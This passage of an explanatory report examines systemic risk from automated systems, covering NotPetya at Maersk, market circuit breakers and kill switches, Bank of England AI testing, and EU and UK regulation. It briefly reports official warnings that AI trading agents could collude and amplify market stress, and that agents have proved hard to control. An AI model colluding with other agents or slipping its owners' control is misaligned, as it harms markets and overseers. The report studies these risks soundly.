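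Withdrawing the data would probably do less harm than quietly altering it. If a port's arrival forecasts suddenly lost their input, staff would know to telephone the shipping lines. If the platform instead moved some arrivals back by a day, the forecasts would still look normal while cranes and lorries stood waiting. This risk is hypothetical, but spoofing has already shown what plausible false positions can do.

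### NotPetya and Maersk

An attack on one country can also hit companies the attackers did not mean to target. On 27 June 2017, hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send out malware known as NotPetya. It spread by itself between computers on a company's network and made the files on them unreadable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

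Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had M.E.Doc on a computer in Ukraine. The malware spread from there through Maersk's global network. The company's ships could still sail, but staff at several of its port terminals could not tell which containers to load or release, and customers could not book online. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days and put its losses at up to $300 million. An American government assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

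Maersk had about 150 copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, but they were normally all online and synchronized with one another. By the earlier correlation formula, 150 backups that fail together give no more protection than one. NotPetya destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut.

NotPetya is good evidence that a conflict can reach a firm through a minor program in one office, which an audit of the firm's forecasting or routing models would never examine. A model's accuracy would not have protected it from the attack. However, NotPetya involved no AI, and world trade as a whole continued.

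### Whether dependence restrains governments

An older view is that mutual dependence makes such attacks less likely. According to Farrell and Newman, the international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that global networks have several possible hubs and that imbalances between countries tend to shrink. Nye added that a government will hesitate to launch a cyberattack that could also damage its own economy.

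The 2025 trade dispute between the United States and China gives this argument some support. That October, China announced broad new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors and electronics. Within weeks, the two governments reached a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended an expansion of its own export restrictions. Each country could hurt the other, and both held back from escalating, although the earlier chip restrictions stayed in place.

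NotPetya is evidence against the idea that mutual dependence restrains governments. The malware hit Rosneft, Russia's largest oil company, among other firms. If the attribution to Russia is right, the risk of damage at home did not stop the attackers, perhaps because they did not foresee how far the malware would spread. The conflict around Hormuz is even harder to reconcile with this idea, because most of Iran's oil exports leave through the strait. Mutual dependence seems to restrain governments better in a trade dispute than in a war that one of them believes threatens its survival.

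A country can reduce its exposure by building its own version of a service, but this costs money every year. Suppose a second port data system costs $5 million a year and a cut-off would cost $200 million. The system pays for itself only if the chance of a cut-off is above 2.5% a year. That chance is hard to estimate because it depends on another government's decisions. Having a second system also makes a threat to cut off the first less useful, a benefit this calculation doesn't include.

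Local versions can also perform worse. A country that trained a weather model only on its own weather would lose examples from other oceans like those that helped in Sun and colleagues' hurricane experiment. It would also need foreign observations to start each forecast. The country could avoid much of this loss by keeping a national model while continuing to share data.

The National reports that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has urged ships to make sure they can navigate with charts and maps if they lose GPS. These would help a captain avoid running aground, but they would not give the port's computer the ship's position. A former head of UK Space Command told a parliamentary hearing that soldiers with maps and compasses could not fight efficiently, because some 3,000 systems in an army brigade depend on satellites.

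## Tests and brakes for the whole system

A captain who loses GPS can slow the ship down while the crew works out its position. A stock exchange has a similar option, because most trades can wait a few minutes and a pause gives people time to find out whether a price fall has a real cause. Brokers can also block a faulty order before it reaches the exchange. American share trading has four brakes of this kind:

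| Brake | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order that is too large, badly priced or beyond a credit limit | That order |
| Firm's kill switch | A decision by the firm's staff or its monitoring program | All the firm's waiting orders |
| Price band | A share stuck at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds | Trading in that share, for five minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 since the previous close | All share trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

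### Limits inside a firm

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the American rule on pre-trade limits, in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that reject an order if it would take a customer past its credit limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, even when the orders come from a customer's program. Knight Capital was subject to this rule in 2012. It lost about $10 million a minute on average, so a working limit that stopped its orders after five minutes would probably have saved most of the money.

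The European Union's equivalent rules are part of MiFID II, a financial markets law that has applied since 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm needs limits on the price, value and volume of its orders, and a cap on how many times a strategy can repeat before a person must switch it back on. It also needs a kill function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders on every exchange. A kill function stops the damage from growing but doesn't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares.

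In May 2022, Citigroup's trading controls in London stopped only part of a mistaken order. A trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion, over 3,000 times the intended amount, went to an execution algorithm that began selling it in small pieces. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, and by then Swedish shares had briefly fallen by as much as 8%. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. They found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it, and that the bank had no control that would have rejected the whole order.

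National regulators in the EU have applied the MiFID II rules in different ways. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, gave them a briefing on the areas where practice had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. The briefing also touches on AI. The law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that the briefing is not binding.

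The most useful point for AI in ESMA's briefing may be which trades the rules cover. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading counts as algorithmic when a computer decides any aspect of an order beyond where to send it. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* adds that this holds even when people intervene. So the rules probably apply if a language model sets the size of an order and a trader only clicks to confirm it, but probably not if the trader reads the model's summary of the news and then works out the order alone.

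### Price bands and market-wide halts

American exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares after the Flash Crash of 2010. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the lowest offer drops to $47.50 and buyers don't accept it within 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

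The average follows the price, so the band catches sudden falls and misses slower ones. A share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would never reach the edge of its band, but after an hour it would have lost 39% of its value. The market-wide breaker can catch a slow fall because it measures from the previous day's close, but only if the S&P 500 as a whole is falling.

That breaker went off four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, each time at 7%. Selling continued after the halts. The S&P 500 closed 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March, but it never reached the 13% limit. An industry group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended. However, the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

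### The halts of 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and funds. The S&P 500 was down just over 5% at its lowest, which was not enough to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker.

Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. The price of such a fund usually stays close to the value of its holdings, because market makers buy the fund when its price falls below that value and sell the shares it owns. That morning many of those shares had not opened or had stopped trading. Market makers couldn't be sure what the funds were worth, or protect themselves by selling the holdings, so many stopped buying. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below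 its previous close, although the index fell only about a fifth as far.

Every halt followed the rules. A halt in one share works well because traders can still use prices from the rest of the market to judge what the share is worth. When hundreds of related shares and funds stop and start at different times, each halt removes a price that traders need to value the others. Exchanges later changed the auctions so that a halt lasts longer if the share would otherwise reopen at an extreme price. This makes repeated halts less likely, but market makers may still lack prices for a fund's holdings.

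### Why traders may sell before a halt

Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the price limit that triggers the halt seems to pull the price towards it.

Suppose an investor needs cash by tonight. Selling immediately means accepting 1% less than the current price. Waiting costs nothing on average unless the market closes early, in which case the investor has to find the cash elsewhere at a cost of 5%. Selling immediately is better if the chance of an early close is above 1/5. If prices move at random with no trend, the chance of reaching the limit is

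P = 2 × P(Z > d/s),

where *d* is the distance to the limit, *s* is the typical price movement in the time left and *Z* follows a standard normal distribution. If *s* is 2%, the chance is about 5% when the limit is four points away, and 32% when it is two points away. It passes 20% at a distance of about 2.6 points, and the investor sells. If many investors are in the same position, their sales push the price closer to the limit and give others a reason to sell.

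In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with two limits set very close together. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index fell from the first limit to the second within about six minutes of reopening. On 7 January the same fall took about two minutes, and the market closed after roughly 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

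By the formula, an investor returning after China's first halt faced a 32% chance of an early close and would have sold at once. After a first halt in the United States, the next limit, a 13% fall, is six points away, and the chance of reaching it is only 0.3%. If panic doubled the typical movement to 4%, the chances would be 62% in China and 13% in the United States. The second American halt would also harm an investor less than China's early close, because it lasts only 15 minutes.

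The selling also had causes other than the breaker. China had just published weak manufacturing figures, its currency was falling, and investors expected large shareholders to sell when a temporary ban ended. Shares kept falling for weeks after the suspension. Still, the speed of the second fall on both days is consistent with the magnet effect, and the small gap between the two limits was a mistake that other exchanges can avoid.

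### A kill switch for AI traders

In a June speech at a European Central Bank forum, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raised the possibility of a brake that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a "market meltdown". She presented it as a question for research, though CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes it as one of several measures under consideration. Such a brake would be a bigger change in Europe than in the United States, because European exchanges halt shares individually and have no common market-wide circuit breaker.

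The brake would work like the existing American one if it stopped all trading. To stop only the AI traders, someone would first have to identify them. MiFID II already requires firms to label orders in which an algorithm made the decision, but the label doesn't show whether the algorithm learned its strategy or follows fixed rules.

Switching off every algorithm would also remove the ones that are buying. In the earlier example of four funds forced to sell, losing the one algorithm that was buying raised the total fall from about 1.7% to 5%. But if only the sellers were stopped, investors who expected this would try to sell first.

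Brakes are weakest in private markets and where trading is split between many venues, as Adrian (2026) warned. In the crypto crash of October 2025, no authority could pause all the exchanges at once, so a halt on one would have left traders selling on the others.

### Testing how firms react to each other

Regulators can look for dangerous combinations of behaviour before a crisis. In 2023 the Bank of England began a system-wide exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. It gave them the same hypothetical ten-day shock to interest rates and asset prices. Each firm worked out its losses and the cash it would need, then reported what it would sell and whom it would ask for loans. The Bank combined the answers, estimated how the firms' actions would affect prices, and ran a second round with the firms.

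This reveals conflicts that separate audits miss. Suppose five funds each plan to borrow £10 billion in a crisis, but their banks plan to lend only £20 billion in total. Each fund's plan is sensible on its own, but together the funds would be £30 billion short. In the real exercise, whose results it published in November 2024, the Bank found that some funds expected to borrow against their government bonds when their banks would not have been willing to lend.

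An exercise like this needs data on what each firm owns, how much it has borrowed and which limits would force it to act. It also relies on managers' guesses about their own behaviour. Automation could make these predictions more reliable, because a firm could run its trading algorithm on the scenario and report the result. A firm that uses a language model would have to run the scenario many times, because the model can make different choices each time.

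The exercise took well over a year, but the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics argues that a crisis that once took days or weeks can now unfold in minutes or hours. A system-wide exercise is therefore too slow to guide authorities during a crisis, but it can help them set limits and emergency lending rules in advance.

The Bank is also testing AI traders directly. Project Logos is a joint project with Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. According to BIS (2026), the researchers will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. BIS's *Project Logos* lists what they want to learn:

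- how the models behave compared with traders that follow simple rules
- what makes them act alike
- whether they amplify a shock
- what could change their behaviour

The partners do not appear to have published any findings yet. The closest evidence comes from the experiments by Anand and colleagues and by Ross and colleagues, in which the models' similarity sometimes stabilised the market and sometimes destabilised it.

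Project Logos needs no confidential data because its traders are invented. To apply the results to a real market, the Bank would have to know which models firms use, what instructions they give them and how much money the models control. The latest British survey, which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in October, covers only part of this. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with "conditional autonomy" and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that these detailed answers came from 105 firms, so 2% is about two firms.

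### Do AI systems need their own rules?

British regulators have long preferred technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever tools a firm uses. A limit on order size works whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose the size. These rules also don't go out of date with each new model. Breeden (2026) recalled in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that many firms had told the Bank they saw no regulatory barriers to using AI safely.

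Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that in January the Committee's members accused the Bank and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. The Committee called for stress tests designed for AI. Breeden rejected the accusation in her reply on 1 April. She agreed that stress tests were valuable, but said the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its existing tests.

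Her tone had changed by the end of June, when she told the European Central Bank's forum that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. CNA called this a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough, but her April letter had already said that the technology-neutral approach was under review.

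Other officials have not moved towards new rules as she has. Legal 500 reports that in October the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Committee he wanted to make full use of existing powers before asking for more. In November, Jonathan Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder for others to trade, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Hall was then an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank that looks for threats to the whole financial system. He stressed governance and accountability but did not call for new regulations. He compared AI agents to the people whom investors already trust to act for them, whose aims may also differ from the investors' own.

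Hall seems to have grown more worried about the risk over the year. Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, quotes him telling the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that it was the regulators' job to monitor whether AI was spreading as they expected. The Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. In its November 2026 assessment, the Financial Policy Committee still considered agents to be of limited use in the most important financial functions, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The Bank also noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it can be to control agents, both singly and in groups.

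Most rules apply to one firm at a time, which is a harder problem than whether they should mention AI, the subject of much of this debate. The Financial Policy Committee acknowledged that AI agents could speed up withdrawals and sales even if every agent did what its owner intended. A new rule requiring each firm to test its own agent would not prevent this, whether the rule was specific to AI or technology-neutral. Market-wide limits on borrowing might prevent it, and they would apply equally to funds that use no AI.

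International guidance has the same gap. The Financial Stability Board called in June for tighter safeguards on AI agents and has set out 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. The areas Business Quarter lists, including management oversight, testing and incident management, mostly concern what a firm does internally.

Better reporting of accidents could help regulators see patterns across firms. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will extend its rules on major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near-misses. If several firms reported in the same week that their agents had tried to sell the same bonds, the FCA could investigate before a crash. Such reporting depends on firms recognising a near-miss, which is difficult when an agent has followed its instructions.

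### Supervising shared suppliers

Supplier rules come closer to dealing with the whole system, because a regulator can examine one company on which many others depend. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to finance since January 2025. In November 2025, European regulators named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The regulators can inspect these suppliers, recommend changes and fine those that don't cooperate. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models, though several sell access to them.

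Britain has a similar system but has been slower to use it. The Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical, and the Treasury Committee wanted it to name the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. Breeden wrote in April that Treasury officials were still gathering evidence.

Until regulators examine a supplier, its customers must rely largely on what it tells them. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly important, and 81% of firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for such systems. A contract can compensate a firm after an outage but doesn't keep payments moving during one. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank warned in November about the danger of depending on a single supplier, citing recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's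 cloud services.

Breeden has suggested more expensive protection. One bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as banks in Ukraine have prepared to do since 2022. Important firms might also have to keep a completely separate backup system, or show that they could rebuild their main systems on empty computers. These measures would help after a cyberattack or a bad update, but would help less if two banks' separate systems contained the same faulty model.

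These supplier regimes protect financial firms. A port and a bank may rent computers from the same cloud company, but a financial regulator will judge how critical that company is by how its failure would affect the bank. Another EU law, NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties for many energy, transport and cloud companies. It covers security and reporting, so regulators applying it would not normally find out that several ports relied on the same poor forecasting model.

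### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to every sector but puts its strictest duties on uses that it lists as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The main uses discussed in earlier sections compare as follows:

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
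| Scoring a company's creditworthiness | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the Act makes an exception for it |
| Trading shares or bonds | No |
| Forecasting the weather | No |
| Keeping road traffic or supplies of electricity, gas, heating or water safe | Yes, if the AI is a safety component |
| Ordering stock or planning freight routes | No |

The Act has separate rules for AI built into regulated products such as vehicles and aircraft. They could apply to the software that steers a lorry, but not to a program that decides which shops the lorry visits.

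A weather model could still affect the electricity supply through the forecasts that grid operators use to set reserves. A system that automatically disconnects overloaded power lines would probably count as a safety component, while a forecast that people consult several days ahead probably would not. A system that turns the forecast directly into instructions for power plants is harder to classify.

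The list makes sense as a way to protect individuals, because a credit model that treats someone unfairly can do them serious harm without affecting the rest of the economy. But it is a poor guide to systemic risk, because a model that trades government bonds or orders stock for thousands of shops may never make a decision about a particular person.

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Narrow trading and ordering models usually need far fewer, but the harm they can do depends more on how many firms use them and how much money or stock they control than on the size of the training run. Their omission matters less for trading, which MiFID II already covers, than for weather and freight, which have no comparable rules for algorithms.

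### Fallbacks for weather and freight

Outside finance, protection depends less on stopping a system than on having a replacement ready. A weather service that stops trusting its model during a hurricane needs another forecast straight away, and a hospital still needs its deliveries when a routing program fails.

Electricity grids are a partial exception. They can automatically disconnect some districts to keep the rest of the network running, as ERCOT is set up to do. This resembles a stock market circuit breaker, but people who lose power in cold weather suffer much more than investors who have to wait to sell.

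For weather services, the obvious replacement for a learned model is a physical one. In 2020 the British government committed £1.2 billion over ten years to supercomputing for the Met Office, the national weather service. Learned models cost very little to run by comparison, but most still need starting states from a physical system, so switching to one would not save the whole amount. Running both kinds of model also provides a warning when their forecasts differ. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms badly underestimated Hurricane Lee, and a physical forecast of a much stronger storm would have given an emergency manager a reason to doubt it.

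In logistics, spare stock is the simplest replacement for a late delivery, but firms tend to hold less than is best for society. Under the earlier stock formula, a factory that loses $9 on each missing drum of a chemical and $1 on each leftover one should hold enough to meet demand 90% of the time. If each missing drum also costs the factory's customers $90, the best level for the factory and its customers together is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%. With the typical error of 64 drums from the earlier example, that raises the safety stock from about 82 drums to 149. The factory would pay to store the extra 67 drums, while its customers would get most of the benefit.

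Customers could pay for the extra stock through a contract, or a government could buy a reserve of essential goods. Both are harder when nobody knows which product will run short, and spare stock goes out of date.

Manual operation needs spare people. Suppose an airline's schedulers can each handle ten changes an hour, and an ordinary day brings 100 changes an hour, so ten schedulers are enough. A storm that brings 300 an hour requires 30, so the airline must keep another 20 trained and on call. It could use fewer if it cancelled flights early to reduce the number of changes. Southwest did this in December 2022, but only after the backlog had grown for several days. The extra schedulers would also need regular practice without the software, because people who only watch a program do the work will be slow when they have to take over.
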